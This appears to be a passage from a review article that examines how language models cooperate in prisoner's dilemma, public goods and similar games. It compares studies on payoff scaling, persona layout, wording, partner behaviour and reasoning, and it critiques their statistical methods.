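
### Five models at ten scales

Han and colleagues used ten multipliers: 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. Five models played copies of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each agent's persona instruction was either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish", and neither agent knew the other's instruction. With four pairings of personas and ten repetitions of each setup, there were 10,000 games of ten rounds each.

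The games ran on FAIRGAME, a software framework for testing language models with game theory. A researcher writes a file that sets the payoffs, number of rounds, model and language, and the software fills in a prompt template, runs the game and logs every round. Han and colleagues kept FAIRGAME's prisoner's dilemma prompt and added the multiplier. They also added a check that blocks the results tables if any games are missing or if the recorded penalties don't match the intended scale.

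These are the cooperation rates at six of the ten scales, with the lowest and highest rates over all ten:

| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 40.1% | 37.1%, 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 54.0% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 43.8%, 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 69.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 68.2%, 87.2% |
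| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 49.4% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 41.1% | 39.9%, 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 65.4% | 86.5% | 27.4%, 91.0% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models when the multiplier was 0.01 and the most cooperative when it was 10. A researcher who used only one of these payoff tables could have ranked Grok first or last, depending on the table.

Even if the scale had no effect, a model's ten average rates would differ by chance, leaving a gap between the highest and lowest. To allow for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and measured the gap after each shuffle. No shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one for four of the models, and only about four of the 2,000 shuffles did for Claude Haiku 4.5.

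Claude's response is small but detectable. Its rate varied by 8 points, and a rough calculation from the published uncertainty suggests that chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 5. Grok's rate varied by almost 64 points, far more than chance could explain.

Grok's cooperation also fell from 87.7 to 65.4 per cent when the penalty multiplier rose from 10 to 100, then recovered to 86.5 per cent at 1,000. The same dip appeared in all five languages, though it was slight in Chinese. A stronger response to larger stakes probably would not produce this pattern, so Grok may have been responding to the particular numbers in the table.

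The effect appeared in the first round, before either agent had seen the other move. Grok's rate of cooperation in that round varied by 76 points across the scales. The history of play therefore could not have started the effect, though it could have altered it later in the game.

### Opposite responses that cancel in an average

As the penalties grew, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok tended to cooperate more, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. A fixed bias against defecting could explain Qwen's decline, but not the rise in the other two. Across the ten scales, GPT's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.85 with Grok's and −0.72 with Qwen's.

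Averaging such models hides much of the variation in each one. If one model goes from 40 to 60 per cent and another from 60 to 40, their average stays at 50. In this experiment, six of the ten pairs of models had negatively correlated responses. The average rate over all five models varied by 15.4 points, while the individual models varied by 24.9 points on average. More games would make the average more precise, but it still would not describe any individual model.

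Much of the average change came from one model, Grok. Han and colleagues separated the effect of scale shared by the models from the effects specific to each. Without Grok, the shared effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.33), although each of the other four models still responded to the scale in its own way. The result is therefore better evidence about individual models than about language models as a class. Three of the five are their developers' smaller models, and Grok ran in its non-reasoning version.

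A single model's average can be misleading in the same way. Claude and Qwen had similar averages over all scales, cooperating in 41.5 and 43.5 per cent of decisions respectively, but Claude's agents made the same choice every time in only 8.6 per cent of cases, compared with 60.4 per cent for Qwen's. Most of Qwen's agents either nearly always cooperated or hardly ever did, depending largely on the persona instruction.

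### "Selfish" agents that cooperated more

Giving an agent a cooperative persona should make it cooperate more. The next table gives the cooperation rate of "cooperative" agents minus that of "selfish" agents, in percentage points. A negative number means the selfish agents cooperated more.

| Model | Multiplier of 0.1 or less | Multiplier of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
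| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty is above 1, the selfish agents cooperated more than the cooperative agents in all five models. At larger scales, Claude's and Gemini's cooperative agents cooperated more, as expected. The persona had almost no effect on GPT, while Qwen's and Grok's selfish agents still cooperated more. Over the whole experiment, Qwen's cooperative agents cooperated in 7.2 per cent of decisions and its selfish agents in 79.8 per cent.

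Han and colleagues also tested a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose cooperative agents cooperated more at every scale, by 57.7 points at the small scales and 68.0 at the others. They left this model out of the main comparison because Google had marked it as a preview, so other researchers might be unable to repeat the test. Their decision is reasonable, but the reversal at small scales did not occur in every model they ran.

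Han and colleagues think the story is the most likely cause for Qwen and Grok. In a police interrogation, "cooperative" could describe a suspect who stays loyal to his partner in crime or one who helps the police. A model that took it the second way would inform on its partner when told to be cooperative, and the experimenters would count that as defection. If so, Qwen's agents were following their instructions, and their cooperation rate was low because they understood "cooperative" differently from the experimenters. Han and colleagues present this explanation as plausible but don't claim to have established it.

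Claude and Gemini reversed only at the two smallest scales, which an ambiguous word cannot by itself explain. The story was the same at every scale, so the numbers must have affected how these models applied the persona.

Some agents may have mistaken the penalties for rewards. If 10, 6, 2 and 0 are read as points won, the table still describes a prisoner's dilemma, but the two moves swap roles. The move the experimenters call cooperation then scores 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0, so it is the selfish choice. An agent that misread the table this way would choose it when told to be selfish.

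### Two flawed translations

The Arabic and Chinese prompts could lead the agent to make that mistake, because they list the four outcomes as penalties and then tell it to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues found this error in FAIRGAME's templates and kept it so that their games would match the published protocol. They therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts and do not attribute differences between them to language or culture.

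The flaw cannot explain all of the persona reversals. Arabic and Chinese account for two fifths of the games. Even if all of Qwen's cooperative agents always defected in those two languages and all of its selfish agents always cooperated, the overall figures would still mean that in the other three languages its selfish agents cooperated at least 66 per cent of the time and its cooperative agents at most 12 per cent.

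Claude's reversal is less certain, because a complete reversal in Arabic and Chinese could produce its 22-point difference at the small scales even if the persona worked as intended in the other languages. Comparing the personas in only English, French and Vietnamese would show how much the faulty wording contributed.

The effect of scale does not depend on the flawed prompts. In four of the five models, cooperation varied most across scales in English. Grok's cooperation rate in English ranged from 14 to 100 per cent, while Qwen's rate in French varied by only 8 points. A test in one language may therefore miss a sensitivity to scale that would appear in another, although the experiment does not show why cooperation varied more in English.

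### Where the sensitivity might come from

Han and colleagues offer four explanations, which may all be partly right. One is that the fixed parts of the prompt could influence the model more or less as the numbers change. This would help to explain why the persona's effect depends on the scale, and it is the only one of the four under which a change in behaviour need not be a mistake.

The models may also process unfamiliar numbers differently. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens, and it splits a number such as 0.06 differently from a whole number. Payoffs below 1 are probably also rare in its training data. Most of the change happened at or below the original scale, which fits this explanation. But a small extra test with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite counts against its simplest version. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about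 one point, whereas raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten.

Differences in how companies later trained their models could explain why Qwen and Grok reversed the persona at every scale while others did not. Finally, the models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. But people's responses are usually modest and tend to go in the same direction within a given game, so the models imitate them poorly at best.

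The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Han and colleagues did not include a version that ranks the outcomes in words without numbers, and they name this as a limitation. If Grok's cooperation and its response to the persona were stable in such a version, the numbers would probably be the cause of the instability.

### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues kept the payoffs the same and changed only the layout of their strategic persona. They tested it as a paragraph of prose, a bullet list, and a table of labels and values.

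In a longer study of the same game, Ye and colleagues report that two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 per cent of decisions with the prose persona and in 23.0 per cent with the bullet list, a difference of 75.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval 62.0 to 88.3). With the bullet list, the average payoff was 1.48 points a round lower, a drop of almost half the 3 points that each agent receives for mutual cooperation.

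They also varied the wording of the game and the presentation of its history. For each kind of change, this table gives the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other:

| Model | Persona layout, first paper | Persona layout, longer study | Wording of the game | Presentation of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
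| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The two papers' results are similar except for DeepSeek, whose gap grew from about 1 point to 7.7. The reason is unclear, but both figures are far below those of the other models. Researchers who tested only DeepSeek might have concluded that layout hardly matters.

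Passing one invariance test evidently does not guarantee passing another. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, rescaling the payoffs changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate by only 8 points, while rearranging its persona in the present experiment changed the rate by about 77 points. The prompts and payoffs of the two experiments differ in many ways, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to describe a whole model as stable or unstable.

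Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points a round more than those with the prose persona. That is the largest gap the rules allow, because defecting against such an opponent pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. The table agents must therefore have defected almost every time, and the prose agents must have cooperated almost every time. The bullet-list agents earned 1.46 points a round less than the table agents, so they defected in roughly a quarter of rounds.

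Agents given the persona as a table cooperated least against all four of Ye and colleagues' programs. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, however, agents with the table cooperated at least as much as agents with the bullet list. The effect of the layout therefore also depended on the opponent, so it would be wrong to call one layout the selfish one.

Playing against a copy usually made the effect larger. The change from prose to bullets shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27.1 points against the four programs and by 75.2 points against itself. The gap also widened for Claude (by 46.2 points) and Gemini (by 28.7). This is probably because one agent's defection provokes the other to retaliate, which provokes further defection. The 75.2-point shift therefore includes the agents' reactions to each other, and the direct effect on one agent's choices may be much smaller.

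DeepSeek, by contrast, responded less to the layout when it played a copy of itself than when it played the programs, by 8.8 points. A response can't be less than zero, so DeepSeek's rate must have shifted by at least 8.8 points on average against the programs. It seemed stable partly because it was paired with itself.

Neither paper establishes why bullets affect GPT-5.2 so much. The model may give the instruction to look for exploitable patterns more weight when it is on its own line than when it is part of a sentence. The wording also differed slightly between layouts. Reordering the bullets, or breaking the original paragraph into lines without changing a word, would show whether the layout itself was responsible.

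### Moral labels and records of past play

For the wording test, Ye and colleagues kept the prose persona and described the same payoffs in three ways. The plain version used the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moral version contrasted cooperating fairly with exploiting the other player. The third version described cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

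The moral labels generally raised GPT-5.2's cooperation, as one might expect from the framing experiments. They had a smaller effect than the persona's layout, and the largest gap between any two wordings was 19.3 points. Cooperation may have had little room to rise, because agents with the prose persona already cooperated almost every time in the layout test.

The risk wording is not a neutral description of the game. Defection is the dominant strategy in a single round, so cooperation is no safer there. Defecting is risky only because it may lead to retaliation in later rounds. An agent that believed the label could therefore have a good reason to choose differently, so this is a weaker test of invariance than a change of layout.

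Ye and colleagues then presented the history of the game either as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics such as each side's cooperation rate. These changes mattered much less, and only GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant difference, of 6.2 points. Gemini's difference was larger, at 13.8 points, but its results varied too much between runs to rule out chance. Ye and colleagues rightly treat such a result as inconclusive, because failing to detect an effect does not show that behaviour is stable.

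### Prompts, models and runs

Given these results, researchers need to test a model with several versions of the prompt, including different layouts and payoff scales, before they claim it is cooperative. To make a claim about language models in general, they need to test several model families and should report each one separately so that opposite responses don't cancel out.

The original GovSim study used one main prompt for each scenario, so its figures may not hold when the same scenario is worded differently. Backmann and colleagues did check a few rewordings of their moral dilemmas.

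The margin of error is much larger when whole games, rather than single moves, are counted as observations. If all 600 decisions in 30 ten-round games were independent, a measured cooperation rate of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 4 points. If every decision in a game were the same, there would be only 30 independent observations, and the margin would be about 18 points. Most experiments fall between these extremes, so treating each move as an independent observation makes the results look more certain than they are.

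Han and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole games. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with larger units, each containing the ten games that shared a model, language and pairing of personas but differed in scale.

With enough versions to compare, a few differences will look significant by chance. Ye and colleagues did not adjust for this in their first paper. In their longer study, they used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. They also ran the versions with matching random seeds. A 75-point gap is easily significant under either method, but these precautions matter for an effect as small as Claude Haiku 4.5's 3.3-point response to the wording of the game.

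Ye and colleagues propose making such checks routine through a robustness audit, a planned series of tests to find out under which changes a conclusion still holds. Researchers first write down their claim. They list the features of the experiment that might affect it, and separate changes to the situation itself, such as who interacts with whom, from changes in how the prompt presents it. Before seeing any results, they choose the versions, models and number of runs, and decide how much the results can vary before the claim no longer holds. They then report the size and uncertainty of each effect and limit the claim to what the results support.

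Researchers who audit a claim can conclude that it is robust, that it holds only under certain conditions, that it depends on how they built the experiment, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Ye and colleagues judged that the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably depends on how the experiment is built, because changing the layout of the persona was enough to overturn it. Their experiments were not full audits, since they do not claim to have fixed the plan in advance or covered every important choice.

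Testing every combination can be too expensive. Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of testing should depend on the claim, with modest checks for an experiment meant to suggest a hypothesis and many for one meant to guide policy. Tests with simple games are often cheap. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their whole study, including failed runs, and the 2,000 games for each model cost between $3.68 and $67. Long simulations with the strongest models would cost far more.

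### Sensitivity in other sciences

A more basic objection is that language models should not be held to a stricter standard than other methods, because all empirical methods are sensitive to the researcher's choices. Results from human experiments depend on who takes part and how the researcher measures the outcome, and results from conventional computer simulations depend on their starting conditions.

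Ye and colleagues accept that methods in other fields are sensitive too, but argue that this supports their case, because those fields have developed ways of dealing with it. Social scientists, for example, may repeat an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and report how often the conclusion holds. Ye and colleagues argue that experiments with language models need similar procedures even more, because prompts can vary in so many ways and it is hard to predict which variations will matter.

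This is a good argument for audits, though it does not show that language models are less consistent than people. People also responded strongly to whether a game was called the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". That effect seems to have come from what they expected of each other. But a bullet list gives GPT-5.2 no new information about its partner, and multiplying every penalty by 100 gives Grok no new information about its incentives. For at least these two models, part of what looked like a disposition to cooperate was a response to the form of the prompt.

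## Whether models respond to partners, incentives and repetition

An agent with a cooperative disposition should ignore the layout of its prompt but still respond to relevant facts, such as how its partner behaves, whether they will meet again, and how much it gives up by cooperating. In experiments that varied these factors, many models reacted to a partner's past moves, and several reacted to the gains from cooperating. Models were worse at taking into account whether the game would continue or whether they would face the same partner again.

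### Opponents that defect more or less often

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play the prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperated with a fixed probability. These models are now obsolete, but the experiment covered partners ranging from constant defectors to constant cooperators. The researchers ran 100 games of 100 rounds at each setting. They gave the models no persona and told them to get as many points as possible in the long run.

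The researchers first had to decide how much of the game's history to include in the prompt. Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 began defecting steadily after five to ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it gradually returned to cooperation and cooperated in every round after about the fiftieth. This return probably reflected difficulty processing the long prompt rather than forgiveness, so the researchers used the ten-round history for all the main games.

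All three models cooperated more with more cooperative opponents, but in different ways:

- Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40 per cent of the time. Its rate rose steeply when the opponent's rate was between 60 and 70 per cent.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and did not reach full cooperation even with one that always cooperated.
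- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds unless the opponent cooperated every time. It then cooperated nearly every time too.

Llama 3's low cooperation rates need not reflect greed, although Fontana and colleagues describe the model as exploitative. A grim trigger player, which defects for good after its partner's first defection, would behave in much the same way. If the opponent defects 10 per cent of the time, its first defection comes in round ten on average, so a grim trigger player cooperates in only about 10 of the 100 rounds. In the researchers' own analysis, grim trigger was the best match for Llama 3 at every setting. A player out to exploit its partner would also have defected against the constant cooperator.

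The program's moves did not depend on the model's, so defecting would have earned the model more points in every round, whatever the program's cooperation rate. The models' greater cooperation with friendlier programs therefore looks like reciprocity rather than a successful attempt to score more points. The models may also have believed that the opponent would retaliate, which they could not easily have ruled out from ten rounds of history.

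The claim in the paper's title is less well supported, because Fontana and colleagues compared the models with people in earlier experiments, who had not played against these programs.

### GPT-4 and a single defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested five models, also now obsolete, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The models were told that each game would last ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. Neutral letters stood for the two moves.

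Three of the opponents were simple programs. This table gives the share of rounds in which each model defected against them:

| Model | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent defects only in round one | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

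Only GPT-4 treated the constant cooperator better than the constant defector. Llama 2 never retaliated in these ten-round games, although it did in the longer games that Fontana and colleagues ran. Ten rounds may have been too few for it to start retaliating, but the different prompts could also explain the result.

GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected only in the first. GPT-4 cooperated in that round and defected in the other nine, earning 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in all ten rounds, it would have earned 72 points and the program 82.

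GPT-4 was more unforgiving than selfish, though Akata and colleagues call it "particularly unforgiving and selfish". It earned 80 points against the partner that always cooperated, but could have earned 100 by defecting in every round. It also cooperated with a copy of itself in all ten rounds, including the last, when defection carries no risk of retaliation. Like Llama 3, it played much like a grim trigger player, who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round.

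To check whether the result depended on the prompt, the researchers changed the letters, the order of the options, the unit of payment and the story around the game. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in almost every version. Its rate of mutual cooperation with the program that defected once was at most 10 per cent for every combination of letters and units except two, both of which paid in coins. GPT-4's behaviour did depend on how its opponent had played.

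GPT-4 also changed its behaviour when given information about its opponent. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again after the defection. People do the same, which is sensible if the defection may have been an accident. GPT-4 may also have taken the sentence about mistakes as a hint that the researchers wanted forgiveness. When the researchers instead told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the highest possible score of 95. It could evidently use a forecast of its partner's behaviour to exploit that partner as well as to restore cooperation.

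GPT-4 behaved no differently in the last round, and it did not adjust when the researchers varied the probability of another round. With these payoffs, cooperating with a grim trigger player is worthwhile for a selfish agent only if that probability is at least (10 − 8)/(10 − 5), or 40 per cent. People often cooperate more when further rounds are likely. Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to reason backwards from the end of a game.

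### Predicting the partner's move first

The same researchers tested GPT-4 on the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. If they choose the same event, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

GPT-4 played this game with a program that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, its predictions were correct from round five, or from round three when it viewed the game as an outside observer.

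Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 alternated from round five, and the share of rounds in which the players' choices matched rose from 50 to 80 per cent. Llama-3-70B showed a similar gap between calculation and choice in GovSim.

The researchers also had 195 people play both games, either with ordinary GPT-4 or with the version that predicted first. In the coordination game, people earned 0.74 more points per round with the predicting version (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 1.15). In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly but people's scores did not detectably change.

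That difference fits the games' incentives. In the coordination game, the best move depends directly on what the partner is about to do, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, predicting the partner's move matters only to a player that cares about reciprocity or later rounds.

### The same partner or a new one every round

A partner who stays for the next round can repay cooperation or punish defection. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* reports human cooperation rates of 56.1 per cent with a fixed partner (92 people) and 28.5 per cent with changing partners (96 people), both in 100-round games.

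The October 2026 paper tested five small open models on the same game: Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompt called the moves blue and yellow and did not name the prisoner's dilemma. It told the model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, but also to choose only to maximise its total points. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got nothing. Defecting therefore gave a player 1 point more than cooperating in any round, whatever the other player did, and with changing partners a defector had little future cooperation to lose.

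None of the models showed a drop in cooperation like the human one. Gemma's rate fell the most, from 93 per cent with a fixed partner to 88 per cent with changing partners. Falcon's stayed above 87 per cent in both conditions. Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi's rate rising from 28 to 50 per cent.

These results are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the change of partner, because the experiment also changed what the agents knew about earlier rounds. With a fixed partner, both agents could see earlier rounds. In the other condition, the agent received no history of its partner's play, and its partner had no memory. Phi may have cooperated more because its prompt no longer listed past defections. Each model also seems to have played only one 100-round game per condition, so a difference as small as Gemma's could easily be due to chance.

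Qwen always cooperated and scored 300 points in both conditions, which is possible only if both players cooperated in all 100 rounds. Because Qwen never met a defection, we also can't tell whether it was cooperating unconditionally or playing tit-for-tat. A better experiment would give the agent the same type of opponent and the same amount of history in both conditions, and change only whether the opponent will return.

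Other models may come closer to human behaviour. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models can reproduce average human behaviour in cooperation games without persona instructions. This is consistent with the poor match found in five small models with one prompt. But matching average behaviour would not show that each agent adjusts to its partners as a person does.

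### What it costs to contribute

Public goods games can vary the cost of cooperation directly. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, groups of three agents played for ten rounds, and each agent either contributed 10 points or kept them. One agent's contribution had these effects at each multiplication factor:

| Factor | Net cost to the contributor | Gain to each of the other two | Net gain to the group |
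|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.33 points | 3.67 points | 1 point |
| 2.0 | 3.33 points | 6.67 points | 10 points |
| 2.9 | 0.33 points | 9.67 points | 19 points |

An agent that gives some weight to the others should contribute more readily as the factor rises. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o all did so, in both English and Vietnamese, for most of the game.

Contributions depended heavily on the assigned persona. Agents told to be selfish contributed about 2 per cent of the time with Claude, 1 per cent with Mistral and never with GPT-4o. The rise in contributions as the factor increased must therefore have come almost entirely from agents told to be cooperative. GPT-4o's cooperative agents contributed much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral's contributed about equally in both.

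Cooperation started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and fell over the ten rounds, more steeply in Vietnamese. The agents knew when the game would end, so they may have been reasoning about the last round. They could also see who had not contributed, and may have stopped giving in response. Games without an announced end would help separate these explanations.

The larger number in the prompt may also have affected the models' choices. When the same researchers multiplied all the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, and Mistral tended to do the opposite. So at least two of the three models that responded to the factor also responded to a change of scale that should not have mattered.

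### A partner that thinks alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told agents that their partner's decision-making was "X% similar to yours", with X ranging from 0 to 100. The prompt also said that both agents could see this similarity score and were independently trying to maximise their own points. The agents played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They earned 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing.

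Philosophers disagree about whether this information should matter. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice will cause. Its choice does not cause its partner's, so it should defect however similar they are. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should also treat its choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose.

Let s be the probability that the partner makes the same choice because it thinks alike. Otherwise, the partner decides independently and cooperates with probability q. On the evidential view, the expected payoffs are

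2s + 2(1 − s)q for cooperating, and

s + (1 − s)(1 + 2q) for defecting.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2s − 1, so cooperation pays when s is above one half, whatever the value of q.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models, ten times at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose from 0 to 100 per cent, they behaved as follows:

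| Models | Response |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from no cooperation to full cooperation |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70 per cent cooperation when the score was 80, then fell to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both moves at every level, with cooperation rising slowly |

GPT-5.4 mini always defected, as causal decision theory recommends, so it did not necessarily misunderstand the prompt. Claude's pattern is harder to defend, because neither theory supports cooperating at 80 per cent similarity and defecting at 100 per cent. In its written reasoning, Claude sometimes calculated the payoffs of matching choices and sometimes argued that two identical reasoners would both defect.

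The researchers then repeated the experiment with five of the models and different payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. They also added 3 or 7 points to what each player received when the other cooperated. With b points added, the evidential threshold for cooperation is 1/(2 + b), or 20 per cent for 3 points and about 11 per cent for 7. After this change, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once similarity scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs had no such effect, so this is better evidence of a response to incentives than the public goods results.

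Changing the wording had a larger effect on some models. The researchers replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the percentages, so that 90 per cent similar became 10 per cent different. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Some readers may find a slight difference in meaning between the phrases, but it seems too small to justify such a large change in behaviour.

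Kundu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort only for Gemini. The general pattern was the same at all four settings. At low effort, Gemini moved gradually from defection to cooperation as the score rose, but at high effort it switched sharply at about 50 per cent, as it should according to the calculation.

A similarity score should affect a model's choice only if it is evidence about the partner's decisions. To test whether models follow this rule, the researchers told them that the score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when the score was higher. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but when the score was 100, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some trials when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.

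The models' behaviour also did not carry over well to a public goods game with three players. An agent lost half a unit by contributing one unit, and gained half a unit for each other agent that contributed. If each of the other two matches its choice with probability s, contributing gains it s − 0.5 on average, so the threshold is again one half. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude never contributed at all. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, and it did so at scores of 60 and above.

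### The same models under both kinds of test

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 were in both the similarity experiment and the invariance tests. Claude did poorly in both. Its response to similarity was erratic and depended on the wording. In the invariance tests, its cooperation depended heavily on the layout of its persona, but hardly on the scale of the payoffs.

Grok responded to similarity in a consistent direction when Kundu and colleagues asked it for written reasoning in a single-round game. Its cooperation had varied widely when Han and colleagues rescaled the payoffs, but they used its non-reasoning version in a repeated game. The difference could therefore come from the reasoning, the game or the prompt.

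GPT-4 did better on some tests. It responded similarly to a defection under most changes of label and story, and it used information about its partner. But it ignored the approaching end of the game. In Lorè and Heydari's experiment, describing the other player as a friend made it cooperate every time.

Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to passing both kinds of test. They responded to the benefits of cooperation, were unaffected by the scale of the payoffs and changed little when the word "different" replaced "similar". But Gemini also responded to random scores, and DeepSeek's cooperation did not carry over well to the three-player game.

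Even when the two models cooperated, their cooperation is not evidence that they cared about the other player. The prompt told them to maximise their own points, and both models defected when the prompt did not mention similarity. Their written reasoning usually referred to their own payoff and seldom to the players' combined total. If that reasoning reflects how they decided, they cooperated because they expected it to earn them more.

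## Model family, size and reasoning

More capable models do not consistently cooperate more. In GovSim, only a few of the largest models of 2024 sustained a resource for twelve months. But in public goods games, several reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, contributed much less than ordinary models. These results are partly compatible, because an agent benefits from foresight in a fishery and from free-riding in a single-round public goods game. However, some results do not fit this explanation.

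### Making GPT-4o reason first

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) began with a single-round public goods game. Each of four players contributes all or none of her 100 points. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four, so a player who contributes ends up with 50 points fewer than if she had kept her points. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials.

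Li and Shirado then made GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. With five or six steps, cooperation fell by about 60 per cent. With fifteen steps, GPT-4o contributed in only 33 per cent of trials. In a separate test, they asked the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7 per cent.

The reflection test is the weaker evidence, because asking a model to respond again may suggest that its first answer was wrong. GPT-4o nearly always contributed at first, so almost any change of answer would have lowered the cooperation rate. Repeating the test with a model that defects at first would show whether reflection leads models to defect or just to change their answers.

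In one trial with five reasoning steps, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared them, and finally considered uncertainty and secured its own interest. The prompt gave it no goal, so GPT-4o itself added the assumption that a player should care only about its own points. That assumption doesn't follow from the fact that keeping the points earns a player 50 more.

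### Reasoning models in single-round games

Li and Shirado next compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives double. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points to divide. Each model played each game 100 times:

| Model | Average gift in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
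|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 points | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 points | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 points | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 points | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 points | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 points | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 points | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32.1 points | 96% | 93% |

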